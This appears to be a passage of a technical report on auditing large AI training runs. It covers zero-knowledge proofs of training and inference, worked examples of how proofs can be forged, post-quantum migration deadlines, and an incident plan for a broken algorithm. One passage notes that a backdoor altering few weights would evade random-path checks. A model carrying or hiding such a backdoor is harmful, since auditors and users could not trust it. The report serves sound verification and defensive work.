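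Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that the cryptocurrency industry often calls a proof "ZK" merely because it is short. SNARKs and STARKs, the two best-known families of short proofs, can hide their inputs but don't always do so. A developer with secret weights should ask whether the proof system it is buying hides them.

### One training step as equations

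Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, break a training step into equations for each layer of the network. Let *A* be a table of the layer's inputs, with one row per training example, and *W* the table of its weights. *G* is the error signal that comes back from the layers above, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. Then:

- Z = AW
- next layer's input = Z with every negative number replaced by zero
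- gradient = AᵀG, where Aᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns exchanged
- new W = W − η × gradient

The proof must show that hidden values satisfy all these equations, that the old weights are the ones the previous step produced, and that the examples come from the committed dataset.

Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, which are whole numbers, so zkDL multiplies every value by 2¹⁶ and rounds it. These systems handle addition and multiplication directly, but not the training step that replaces negative numbers with zero. For that step, the prover splits each number into bits, shows that every bit *b* satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, and uses the sign bit to decide whether to keep the number. The proof covers this whole-number version of training, so a developer who trained with ordinary floating-point numbers would have proved a slightly different calculation from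 the one its GPUs performed.

### Checking a matrix multiplication at random points

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication. Suppose the prover claims that Y = XW, where a semicolon separates the rows:

X = (1, 2; 3, 4)  W = (5, 6; 7, 8)  Y = (19, 22; 43, 50)

The verifier could repeat the multiplication, but that would take too long for large tables and would reveal the weights. Instead, they do the following:

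1. The prover commits to all three tables.
2. The verifier picks two random numbers, say u = 2 and v = 3. The prover blends the two rows of *X* with the weights 1 − u and u, which gives −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6). It blends the two columns of *W* with 1 − v and v, which gives (8, 10). Blending both the rows and the columns of *Y* gives the single number 100.
3. If the multiplication is correct, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must also equal 100, and it does. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50 in *Y*, the blended value would be 106.
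4. To avoid sending both lists, the prover sends the polynomial g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t². At t = 0 it equals 5 × 8, and at t = 1 it equals 6 × 10, so the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 100.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say t = 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. The prover shows that the commitments to *X* and *W* give 9 and 16 at this point, and 9 × 16 = 144.

Cryptographers call steps 4 and 5 a sumcheck. For lists of 1,024 numbers instead of two, it takes ten rounds. In the zero-knowledge version, the prover also adds random masks so that even these few numbers reveal nothing. The random numbers come from about 2²⁵⁵ possibilities, so a false claim almost never passes by luck. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts that chance below 2⁻²⁰⁹ for a full pass through a language model.

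zkDL and zkLLMPoT both use Pedersen commitments. The prover commits to the first row of *X* by computing

C₁ = [1]G₁ + [2]G₂ + [r₁]H

where G₁, G₂ and H are public points on an elliptic curve and r₁ is random. The second row gives C₂ in the same way. The verifier can compute −C₁ + [2]C₂, which is a commitment to the blended row (5, 6), without knowing any number in the table. The prover then only has to prove one fact about that blended row, that it gives 9 at t = 4.

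### From logistic regression to language models

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), by Sanjam Garg and colleagues, introduced the first practical system, which covers logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes Kaizen, which extended such proofs to gradient descent on image-recognition networks and doesn't require the developer to fix the number of steps in advance. ZkAudit, from the same year, also lets the developer answer an auditor's questions about the data and the model, for example about copyright, without revealing either.

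*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) presents a system for proving the fine-tuning of language models. It covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT (October 2026) instead proves how well a finished checkpoint performs on a test and does not cover the training.

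| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour to commit | 350 MB | 30 s |
| zkDL | Training steps, 1,024 at a time | 10 million | 0.86 s per step | 9 kB per step | 0.19 s per step |
| Kaizen | Training steps | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
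| ZkAudit | Training steps | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning steps | Not stated | 17–31 s per step | 4.1 MB for the run | 0.18 s |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished checkpoint | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s, plus 2–3 minutes to commit | 17–21 MB | Under 0.5 s |

The figures for Kaizen, ZkAudit and Garg's system come from the comparison by Liang and colleagues, who reran only Garg's system. The systems proved the training of different networks on different machines, so their times are only roughly comparable.

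zkDL is fast because it treats similar calculations from many layers and steps as one large calculation. If it proves each step separately, it takes 6.2 seconds per step instead of 0.86. Its first summary, posted by the IACR (2023), an association of cryptographers, claimed proofs for a network with 200 million parameters in under a minute per step. The later version of the paper gives 10 million as its main result, so the larger figure is weak evidence of what the system can do.

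The method from Akgül and colleagues has the features an auditor would most want. A developer can prove that it kept to a limit, such as a maximum number of medical examples per pass through the data, without revealing which examples it used. When the team secretly changed the learning rate or another setting, the proofs failed. The changes needed to make training provable raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2–3%.

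The reported speed is hard to believe, however. Each step processes 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), or 131,072 tokens. zkLLMPoT needs about 16 seconds to prove a single forward pass, the calculation from input to output, over 512 tokens for a model with only 125 million parameters. Akgül's team reports proving 256 times as many tokens, plus the backward pass that computes the gradients, in 17 seconds on a server with up to four GPUs. The base model, which the paper never names, must be very small, or the proof must leave out much of the work. The paper also reports 10,000 steps for one pass through the data, but 200,000 examples at 64 per step would take only 3,125. Other researchers would need to reproduce the system before an auditor could rely on it.

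The zkLLMPoT figures have a different weakness. The team timed the main operations separately on made-up inputs and added up the results, without producing a complete proof for a real model.

### What a test of a checkpoint can show

With zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts, a measure of how poorly the model predicts them. The auditor could include a book the developer denies training on. An unusually low loss on that book would suggest the model had memorised it.

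Committing to the weights takes about 124–142 seconds per billion parameters on one GPU. At that rate, the final checkpoint of the example run would take 14–16 hours, a trivial share of the cluster's time. But the proof does not show how the weights were produced. A developer who trained on undeclared data, or swapped in another model 1,000 hours into the run, could still prove an accurate test result.

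### The distance to a frontier model

The leading AI companies mostly keep the size of their newest models secret, so this comparison uses Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. It is 40,500 times the size of the 10-million-parameter models in zkDL and Kaizen.

The number of training steps matters too. Meta planned its run for about 1.2 million steps. At Kaizen's 882 seconds per step, proving that many would take 34 years, even for Kaizen's small network.

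zkLLMPoT allows a more generous estimate. Its forward pass over 512 tokens takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so proving one forward pass over all of them would take

(15.6 trillion ÷ 512) × 131 s ≈ 4 × 10¹² GPU-seconds

or almost eight years on 16,000 GPUs. This is for a model about 31 times smaller than Meta's, and it leaves out the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. Nobody can therefore prove the whole example run with current methods.

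Proving a random sample of steps may be more realistic. The developer would commit to the result of every step, and the auditor would draw 300 of the 1.2 million. As with rerun segments, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1% of the steps but would probably miss a single false one. By the same generous estimate, proving 300 steps would take about 17 hours on the whole cluster. Even if it took 20 times longer, it would be done in about two weeks. The auditor would never see the weights. Nobody has built such a system, and its designers would first have to handle the backward pass at this scale.

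### Which proofs a quantum computer could forge

A proof is sound if nobody can produce one for a false claim. Soundness depends on a mathematical assumption, which differs between systems.

| Basis | Examples | Soundness against a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Pedersen commitments, as in zkDL and zkLLMPoT | Lost |
| Elliptic curves with pairings | Groth16, KZG commitments | Lost |
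| Hash functions | STARKs | Expected to hold |
| Structured lattices | LaBRADOR, LatticeFold | No practical attack known, but the recent lattice results cast some doubt on the assumption |

A pairing is an operation on curve points that lets a verifier check a multiplication of hidden numbers. KZG commitments use pairings to make very short proofs, but they need a public setup. In the setup, someone picks a secret number τ, publishes the points P, [τ]P, [τ²]P and so on, and deletes τ.

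Suppose τ = 7 and the prover wants to commit to the polynomial f(x) = x² + 2. It adds [τ²]P and [2]P from the published points and gets [51]P, without learning τ. To prove that f(3) = 11, it divides f(x) − 11 by x − 3. The result is x + 3, so it sends [τ + 3]P, which is [10]P. The verifier uses a pairing to check that

51 − 11 = (7 − 3) × 10

without seeing any of the hidden numbers. If the prover falsely claims that f(3) = 15, the division leaves a remainder and the method fails. A forger who knows that τ = 7 doesn't need to divide polynomials. They calculate (51 − 15) ÷ (7 − 3) = 9 and send [9]P, and the false claim passes.

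Finding τ from P and [τ]P is the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's algorithm solves. An attacker who solves it once can then make false proofs instantly, on a laptop, for every system that uses the same setup. Many systems share a setup because a trustworthy one is hard to organise. More than 140,000 people contributed to the setup that the cryptocurrency network Ethereum created in 2023, and τ stays secret if even one of them deleted their part. This precaution doesn't help against a quantum computer, which can find τ from the published points alone. Groth16 needs a new setup for each program, so breaking one setup affects only that program's users.

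Pedersen commitments need no secret setup, but they fail in a similar way. Suppose the developer commits to the value m = 5 with the random number r = 2, and a quantum computer later reveals that H = [7]G. The commitment is then

[5]G + [2]H = [5 + 14]G = [19]G

The developer can now claim that the value was 12 and the random number 1, because 12 + 7 is also 19.

The secret value stays hidden for the same reason. Because the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, every possible value has exactly one random number that would produce the same commitment. The developer chose that number at random, so all values remain equally likely, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call such a commitment perfectly hiding. An attacker who stores today's commitments therefore can't read the weights later, whereas the secrets in stored key exchanges will eventually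 be recoverable. This protection depends on the developer adding the random number, as it does with a hash of guessable data.

An elliptic-curve proof remains good evidence after elliptic-curve cryptography is broken if an independent log shows that the proof existed before the break. A dated Pedersen commitment to the model's weights is not enough on its own, because after the break the developer can open it to different weights. The developer should therefore also publish a SHA-256 hash of the same weights and prove, before the break, that the hash and the commitment match.

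Hash-based proofs needn't be much larger. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, the STARK version of the final proof was 5.7 megabytes instead of 4.1 and slightly faster to check. But their design commits to the data limits with Pedersen or KZG commitments, so a forger with a quantum computer could still fake compliance with those limits. A buyer has to check every part of a proof system, including the hash function. Many systems use the Poseidon hash because it is easier to prove, though it is less studied.

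### False proofs without a quantum computer

In the matrix example, the verifier picked its random numbers only after the prover had committed, because a prover who knew them in advance could have made up a false table that passes. But a proof that others can check years later can't depend on a live exchange with a verifier. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's choices with a hash function. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next random number. Anyone can repeat the hashing later to check it.

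Designers usually argue that this is secure by treating the hash function as perfectly random. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this argument can fail for a standard proof system that checks a calculation layer by layer with sumchecks. They constructed a program that computes the proof system's own hash function. The program can therefore compute the supposedly random numbers in advance, which let them produce an accepted proof of a false result. The attack works for any hash function and needs neither a quantum computer nor a collision. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it allows false proofs but still gives the same outputs, so testing the program's behaviour wouldn't reveal the change.

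Designers of such systems can reply that the attacker has to choose the program, but in most applications the verifier knows and approves it in advance. They can also make the hash function too complex for the proved program to compute. Later in 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a version of this defence that combines the hash with an additional computational task.

The reply about approved programs is less reassuring in a training audit, because the developer normally writes the training program. zkDL and zkLLMPoT both rely on sumchecks, though the 2025 attack doesn't directly target either. An auditor can have independent experts translate the training program into equations, or can avoid the method by picking the random numbers during a live session with the developer. Sun and colleagues describe their protocol in this live form. A regulator who reads the transcript later has to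 trust that the auditor didn't reveal the numbers in advance.

### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

Creating a full cryptographic proof of a calculation typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a check that takes much less work. It applies to inference, which means running a finished model, and is meant to catch a company that charges for one model and secretly runs another.

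The company commits to every intermediate value of the calculation with a Merkle tree. The customer picks one of the output values at random, asks for all the values that fed into it, and checks that it follows from those values and the model's committed weights. If it does, the customer picks one of those values and repeats the check on it, until the path reaches the input.

Checking isolated values at random didn't work well, because two models often differ noticeably only in the later layers. A complete path always includes those layers and ends at an input that the company can't change.

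This reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the check caught substantially different models. Several attempts to construct false intermediate values also failed. But the security argument covers only a company that runs a clearly different model, and resistance to cleverer cheating is a conjecture based on these tests. The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because the customer sees some of the weights and intermediate values.

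Anchuri and colleagues deal only with inference and note that slower proofs are acceptable for training. In principle, their method could extend to a training step, using a path that starts at an updated weight and leads back through the gradient and the layers to the training data. Two differences make a training step harder to prove than inference.

A training step produces far more values. At the end of Meta's run, one step covered about 16 million tokens. Each of the model's 126 layers outputs 16,384 two-byte values per token, so the layer outputs alone take up 66 terabytes per step. The hosts in the example run would have to hash that much every seven seconds.

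The check is also less likely to reach the falsified part. A language model's output for one token has tens or hundreds of thousands of values, while a training step changes all 405 billion weights. If a developer falsified 1% of the weights, 300 random paths would very probably include one that starts at a false weight, but the check would fail only if such a path also passed through the false calculation. A backdoor that changes few weights would be much harder to find.

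The developer could avoid most of the hashing by committing only to the weights during the run. After the auditor draws a few steps, the developer would repeat those steps and commit to their intermediate values. The auditor could then check random paths without needing a cluster. This could become a low-compute first check for widespread fabrication, if researchers can show that a developer can't construct false intermediate values for a step it knows the auditor will examine.

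## Setting the timetable and preparing for a sudden break

Every way of checking the example run, from signed firmware to zero-knowledge proofs, relies on cryptographic algorithms that may need replacing. Governments have set dates for replacing them in their own systems and for some of their suppliers. Most AI developers have to choose their own dates, and they also need a plan in case an algorithm is broken sooner.

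### The official deadlines and whom they bind

The United States has set the firmest dates. Executive Order 14412, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), directs the White House budget office, OMB, to require post-quantum key exchange by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031 in the federal government's most important civilian systems. OMB did so two days after the order in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), which also applies the same dates to other systems with highly sensitive data and gives agencies until 2035 for the rest. Agencies must also support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030.

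Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. But the order covers only selected systems and gives signatures an extra year.

Neither document binds a private AI developer directly. The planned procurement rule could bind developers that supply the government, but the order doesn't define the "covered contractors" to which it would apply. Officials have until 19 December 2026 to propose the rule, and it creates no duty until a final version takes effect.

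According to Help Net Security, NIST's final transition report of October 2026 deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. Data owners may still use a deprecated method but have to assess the risk. NIST notes that earlier transitions of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

National security systems follow the NSA's list of algorithms, CNSA 2.0. Otto reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Older systems that can't run them face removal by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. Suppliers may still quote later dates from the NSA's 2022 timetable. FedScoop's *NSA sets 2035 deadline for adoption of post-quantum cryptography* reported that browsers, servers and cloud services had to use the new suite exclusively by 2033. Federal News Network's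 *NSA releases ‘post-quantum’ guidance for national security system owners, operators and vendors* (2022) gave a 2030 deadline for firmware and software signing to do the same. These were deadlines for completing the change, so new products bought from 2027 still need the algorithms.

The suite also affects the design of a training record. Stern lists SHA-384 and SHA-512 for general hashing, but not SHA-256, and doesn't list SLH-DSA. A developer with a national-security customer should therefore build its Merkle trees with SHA-384 and treat SLH-DSA as an addition to ML-DSA-87.

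Outside the United States, most of the dates are recommendations. techUK's *UK post-quantum cryptography* compares them:

| Source of the dates | Whom they cover | Dates | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and OMB memorandum | Federal civilian agencies | Priority systems: key exchange 2030, signatures 2031; the rest 2035 | Binding |
| NIST's transition report | Users of NIST standards, mainly federal agencies | Old methods deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Binding for federal use |
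| CNSA 2.0 and related policy | US national security systems | New purchases from January 2027; incapable older systems out by 2030 | Binding |
| UK | Organisations generally | Plan by 2028, highest priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 | Advisory |
| EU | Member states and critical infrastructure | National plans and pilots by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by 2030, medium-risk by 2035 | Coordinated plan; national rules differ |
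| Australia | Organisations generally | Everything by the end of 2030 | Advisory, but contracts can require it |
| Japan | Government agencies | 2035 | Government target |

According to Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption*, critical infrastructure in the EU should move to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible, and by 2030 at the latest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its dates after the American warnings of December 2026.

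### What cloud providers' dates leave to the customer

Google aims to finish its migration by 2029 and Cloudflare by 2027. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle joined a public statement supporting the transition, according to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, but customers can't infer a delivery date from general support.

A provider's migration date covers only the provider's own systems. If the developer of the example run rents its 2,000 hosts, the provider controls the firmware, management controllers and network, but the developer still controls the training program, the audit record, its own certificates and the keys that protect its checkpoints. If the provider's storage service offers ML-KEM but the developer's copying program uses an old library, the connection may fall back to X25519 alone.

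Vought tells federal agencies to agree with each cloud provider on who is responsible for which part of the migration. A private customer should do the same and ask for a migration date for each service it uses, including storage, logins, key management, host firmware and attestation. It should also ask when the provider will turn off the old algorithms, because a service that still accepts them remains open to forgery.

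### Mosca's rule

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple way to judge whether a migration is starting in time. Let *x* be the number of years that something has to stay protected, *y* the number of years the migration will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old algorithm. The migration is late if

x + y > z

because whatever the old algorithm protects on the last day of the migration still needs protection *x* years later.

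The table covers an early break, five years after 1 January 2027, and a late one, fifteen years after that date. Both cases assume that the operator keeps buying machines with RSA-only boot checks until the end of 2027 and uses each for six years. They also assume that the developer needs six months to change the signatures on its ten-year record, that the weights stay valuable for five years, and that replacing the key exchange and the old wrapped keys takes one year.

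| | *x* | *y* | *x + y* | Break in 2032 (*z* = 5) | Break in 2042 (*z* = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines bought in 2027 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 years late | 8 years to spare |
| Training record | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 years late | 4.5 years to spare |
| Stored weights | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 year late | 9 years to spare |

With the early break, all three are late, but they need different remedies. A machine delivered on the first day of 2027 would still be in service a year after the break, so buying faster doesn't solve the problem. The operator has to buy machines with post-quantum boot checks or plan early retirement for machines that lack them.

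For the weights, the developer can almost eliminate the delay by changing the key exchange and the wrapped keys within a few weeks, which lowers the sum to about five years. But five years of secrecy may be too short for a model that could help someone build a weapon. If its weights must stay secret for 15 years, even the late break comes too soon.

Mosca's rule overstates the problem for the record, which seems to be in the worst position. The rule treats protection as fixed when someone creates the data. That is true of encrypted data that a thief has copied, but the owner of a signed record can renew its time stamp before the break. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict the next ten years correctly, as long as it renews the record early enough.

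The rule also needs a value for *z*, which nobody knows. If the undisclosed discoveries behind the NSA's warning included a practical attack on RSA, *z* would already be zero for RSA. Everything that depends on RSA would then be late, and the rule couldn't help decide what to repair first.

### What to do first

The NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026 puts the work in order. It addresses national security systems and the defence industry, but most of it also suits a training cluster. iTnews and TecnoAndroid's *NSA, sei passi per accelerare la crittografia post quantistica* describe six steps:

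1. List every use of cryptography, and give priority to systems that fall short of the NSA's current and previous algorithm suites.
2. Move servers to TLS 1.3, turn on post-quantum key exchange and remove weak options.
3. Prepare certificate authorities and roots of trust for the new algorithms. Until they are ready, use at least RSA-3072 or P-384.
4. Reissue certificates, re-sign firmware and software, and remove old authorities from the list of those that machines trust. Give each certificate an owner.
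5. Install suppliers' updates, starting with systems exposed to the internet, and don't leave the old settings on.
6. Isolate systems that can't be upgraded, and watch live traffic for old algorithms.

The minimum in step 3 helps only against ordinary computers.

This order favours quick changes that reach many systems. Firmware, the riskiest layer of the example cluster, appears only in step 4. In a second list from the same day, summarised by MeriTalk, the NSA prioritises firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust and tells operators to write the new requirements into purchase contracts. An operator can follow both lists at once, because engineers can change server settings while the purchasing department rewrites its contracts.

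For the example cluster, a reasonable timetable would be:

| When | Work |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Give the auditor the Merkle roots of existing checkpoints; require hybrid key exchange between sites; sign new records with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA; take devices with 1,024-bit RSA keys off the management network |
| Every purchase from now on | Require post-quantum checks from the first code the machine runs, and a dated plan for post-quantum attestation |
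| By mid-2027 | Issue ML-DSA certificates to all hosts; re-sign programs and container images; rewrap checkpoint keys; remove old authorities |
| By the end of 2027 | Complete a practice replacement of one algorithm; obtain suppliers' dates for everything still unchanged |
| By the end of 2030 | Retire or isolate machines whose first check accepts only RSA or elliptic curves |

Meeting the last date means retiring some machines before the end of their service lives. That is easier to justify for hosts that train models than for a server that only displays temperature readings.

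### The case for and against hurrying

Cloudflare's Matthew Prince called the situation "no longer a drill", but said there was still some time before anyone released the techniques. There is reason to move quickly regardless of his briefing, because every month of delay adds more recorded traffic, weakly signed records and machines with the wrong boot checks.

In discussing the lattice papers, Ryan of Trail of Bits argued against haste because people who change cryptography in a hurry make mistakes. He expects standards bodies to need weeks or months to assess the new attack. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky, a lattice cryptographer at IBM, also warns against premature changes. IBM helped develop both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so it has an interest in their reputation, but he also recommends cryptographic agility and hybrids.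 The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told Cybernews that the NSA's warning strengthens the case for migrating faster but doesn't justify panic, and that the claim of broken 256-bit curves is only a hypothesis.

Ryan warns against abandoning ML-KEM or ML-DSA in alarm, which is not a reason to stay with RSA or elliptic curves. But the mistakes he fears can happen in any migration, such as a signing server reusing an LMS leaf or a program silently falling back to the old key exchange.

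The developer can therefore make reversible changes quickly and take more time over irreversible ones. Sending a hash to the auditor can't damage the run, and adding a second signature leaves the first intact. Burning a new key into a chip's fuses is permanent, and deleting the only working copy of a wrapped key makes a checkpoint unreadable. Before making an irreversible change, engineers should test it on a few hosts and have a second person check it. At Meta's rate, the example run would have about 87 planned stops in 100 days, so engineers could test during those stops rather than interrupt training for each one.

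### Making algorithms replaceable

NIST (2025) defines cryptographic agility as the ability to replace and adapt algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. Vought makes it a goal for all federal systems by 2030. In the example cluster, agility would mean four things.

**Versioned signatures.** Each signature on the training record has a version number, and the signed data include that number so that nobody can change it. Version 1 might mean ECDSA P-384 alone, and version 2 might mean ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-128s together. The verification program looks up each version in a separate policy file:

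- version 1: accept only if an outside log received the signature before 1 July 2027
- version 2: accept only if both signatures verify

If someone breaks ML-DSA, the developer and auditor change the second line to rely on SLH-DSA alone and introduce version 3 for new records. They don't have to rewrite the program or the old records. Vought similarly wants the algorithm to be chosen in configuration files, not in the compiled program, and recommends libraries that can load new algorithms as separate modules.

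This flexibility makes the policy file a new target, because anyone who can edit it can switch a broken algorithm back on. The developer should sign the file with two algorithms, require two people to approve each change, and record the changes in the outside log.

A device needs spare memory to switch to a new signature algorithm. A P-384 public key and signature together take up 192 bytes, compared with 7,219 bytes for ML-DSA-87 and almost 30,000 for SLH-DSA-256s. A device that reserves 32 kilobytes for a key and signature has room for any of these. Vought's technical appendix gives ML-DSA signatures as roughly 1–2 kilobytes, but they are actually 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, so designers should take sizes from the standard. The processor also needs enough speed and working memory to run the new algorithm.

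A chip should hold the hash of a spare root key that uses different mathematics from the main one, along with the code to check signatures from both. The maker keeps the spare private key offline at another site. If the main algorithm fails, the maker signs new firmware with the spare key, and a fuse disables the main key. Spare keys of the same type as the main key, such as Caliptra's spare LMS keys, help if someone steals the main key but not if someone breaks the algorithm.

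The operator can test its replacement signature scheme in a drill by announcing that ML-DSA has failed and moving 20 hosts, 1% of the cluster, to SLH-DSA. The drill may reveal a program that accepts only ML-DSA, a spare key that nobody can unlock, or a job scheduler whose tokens no longer fit into a request header. The operator can then fix these problems before an emergency.

### An algorithm falls on day 60

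Suppose that on day 60 of the example run, after checkpoint 1,440, researchers publish a practical attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that runs on ordinary computers. The hosts' boot firmware uses RSA, which remains secure. The GPUs' identities and the processors' attestation statements use elliptic curves. The developer has signed the training record with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and logged every root outside the cluster.

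The developer and auditor should agree before the run on who can declare an emergency and on what evidence. A valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed would be enough. They shouldn't wait for a full scientific review, because experts can take a month to check an attack, and pausing the run for a day costs only about $770,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

They also have to decide how long attackers may have had the method. Anthropic gave outside reviewers its lattice papers two weeks before publishing them. If attackers had the method for the same two weeks, everything since day 46 (hour 1,104) is doubtful. If there are signs of earlier use, the doubtful period should start earlier.

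The response could then run as follows:

1. Log checkpoint 1,440 and pause training. Stop all software installations and repairs, and copy the system logs to storage outside the cluster. Leave the hosts switched on, because their virtual machines hold ML-DSA keys in memory and would lose them in a restart.
2. Change the policy file so that every machine rejects elliptic-curve signatures. First make sure that administrators can still log in another way. Block connections that don't use ML-KEM as well, because the attack also breaks X25519. If anyone ever copied a checkpoint over X25519 alone, assume that an eavesdropper can now read it.
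3. Sort the machines. A host that has run without a restart since before hour 1,104 can still identify itself with its ML-DSA key, because the auditor verified that key while elliptic curves were secure. A host that restarted later may be an impostor.
4. Sort the files. Accept a program, dataset or checkpoint if its hash was in the outside log before hour 1,104, or if it has a valid post-quantum signature from a key that the auditor still trusts. Quarantine anything that only an elliptic-curve signature vouches for.
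5. Issue new certificates from an authority that uses ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. Replace passwords and tokens that the hosts sent over connections an impostor could have joined.
6. Re-sign the files that passed step 4.
7. Rerun some or all of the training since hour 1,104, then decide whether to resume.

In step 3, most hosts should pass. At a rate of 860 interruptions per 100 days, about 120 would occur during the two weeks in doubt. If each caused one host to restart, at least 1,880 of the 2,000 hosts would still have their original keys. Technicians could check the remaining 120 in person, matching serial numbers and comparing the firmware with known hashes. A firmware upgrade across the whole cluster during those two weeks would restart every host, so none would still have its original keys.

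Step 6 has to come after step 4, because if the developer simply re-signed everything on its disks, it would give any forged file a genuine new signature. Each new signature should also cover the reason for trusting the file, such as the date its hash entered the log.

The 336 checkpoints since hour 1,104 need separate treatment because an impostor could have joined the run and altered the training itself. Their hashes show only that nobody has changed them since the hosts saved them. Going back to checkpoint 1,104 and training again would remove this doubt, but it takes 14 days and costs about $10.8 million. Rerunning a random sample of 60 of the 336 hours takes two and a half days on the whole cluster and costs about $1.9 million. If an attacker altered 17 of the 336 hours, or 5%, the sample has about a 97% chance of including at least one altered hour. If the attacker altered only one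 hour, the chance is 18%.

If step 3 shows that all the hosts are genuine and the sampled hours match, the developer can reasonably resume from checkpoint 1,440. If any host is an impostor, or a sampled hour fails its rerun twice, the developer should return to the last checkpoint from before the doubtful period. In either case, the training record should include the incident, the results of the reruns and the auditor's opinion.

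The remaining 40 days would also be harder to audit. The GPUs' elliptic-curve identity keys are fixed in the chips, so the auditor could no longer rely on new attestation statements and would need seals, inspections and a larger sample of reruns.

If a different algorithm falls, the same plan applies, but other parts of the cluster become doubtful:

| Broken algorithm | What the developer can no longer trust | What can still vouch for machines and files | Hardest repair |
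|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Signatures on host and GPU firmware; AMD's certificates | Firmware hashes that someone recorded before the break | New chips |
| ML-DSA | New host certificates and hourly manifests | SLH-DSA signatures and logged hashes | Programs with no room for longer signatures |
| SHA-256 | Commitments, Merkle trees and the signatures that use it | A second tree built with SHA-3 | Rehashing data that the developer has deleted |

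### How an outsider can tell that the migration is finished

Vought recommends dashboards that track each agency's progress, but a dashboard shows only what its owner has listed. A figure such as "95% migrated" can also mislead if the missing 5% includes the key that verifies firmware on every host. An auditor, customer or regulator should run tests and choose the machines for them:

| Test | Result to require |
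|---|---|
| Follow some randomly chosen hosts from power-on to the first training step | Every cryptographic check is in the inventory, with its algorithm and owner |
| Connect to each service offering only the old algorithms | The service refuses |
| Record traffic between the sites for a week | No connection uses X25519 or another old method alone |
| Present a record with one of its two signatures damaged | The verification program rejects it |
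| Trace every certificate to its root | No link depends only on RSA or elliptic curves, and hosts no longer trust the old roots |
| Restore an old backup on a test machine | It contains no checkpoint keys wrapped with RSA or elliptic curves, and doesn't bring old settings back |
| Ask for the list of exceptions | Each one has an owner, is isolated from the cluster and has a retirement date |
| Order the replacement of an algorithm without warning | The operator finishes within the time it promised |

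In the last test, the outsider chooses the algorithm and starts the clock. The test should measure the time until the last of the 2,000 hosts rejects the old signatures, and the time until all the hosts have new identities and can train again. For the example cluster, sensible targets would be an hour for the first and a day for the second. The operator should report firmware and chip keys separately instead of averaging them with the other systems, because replacing those keys could take a software update or a new generation of hardware.
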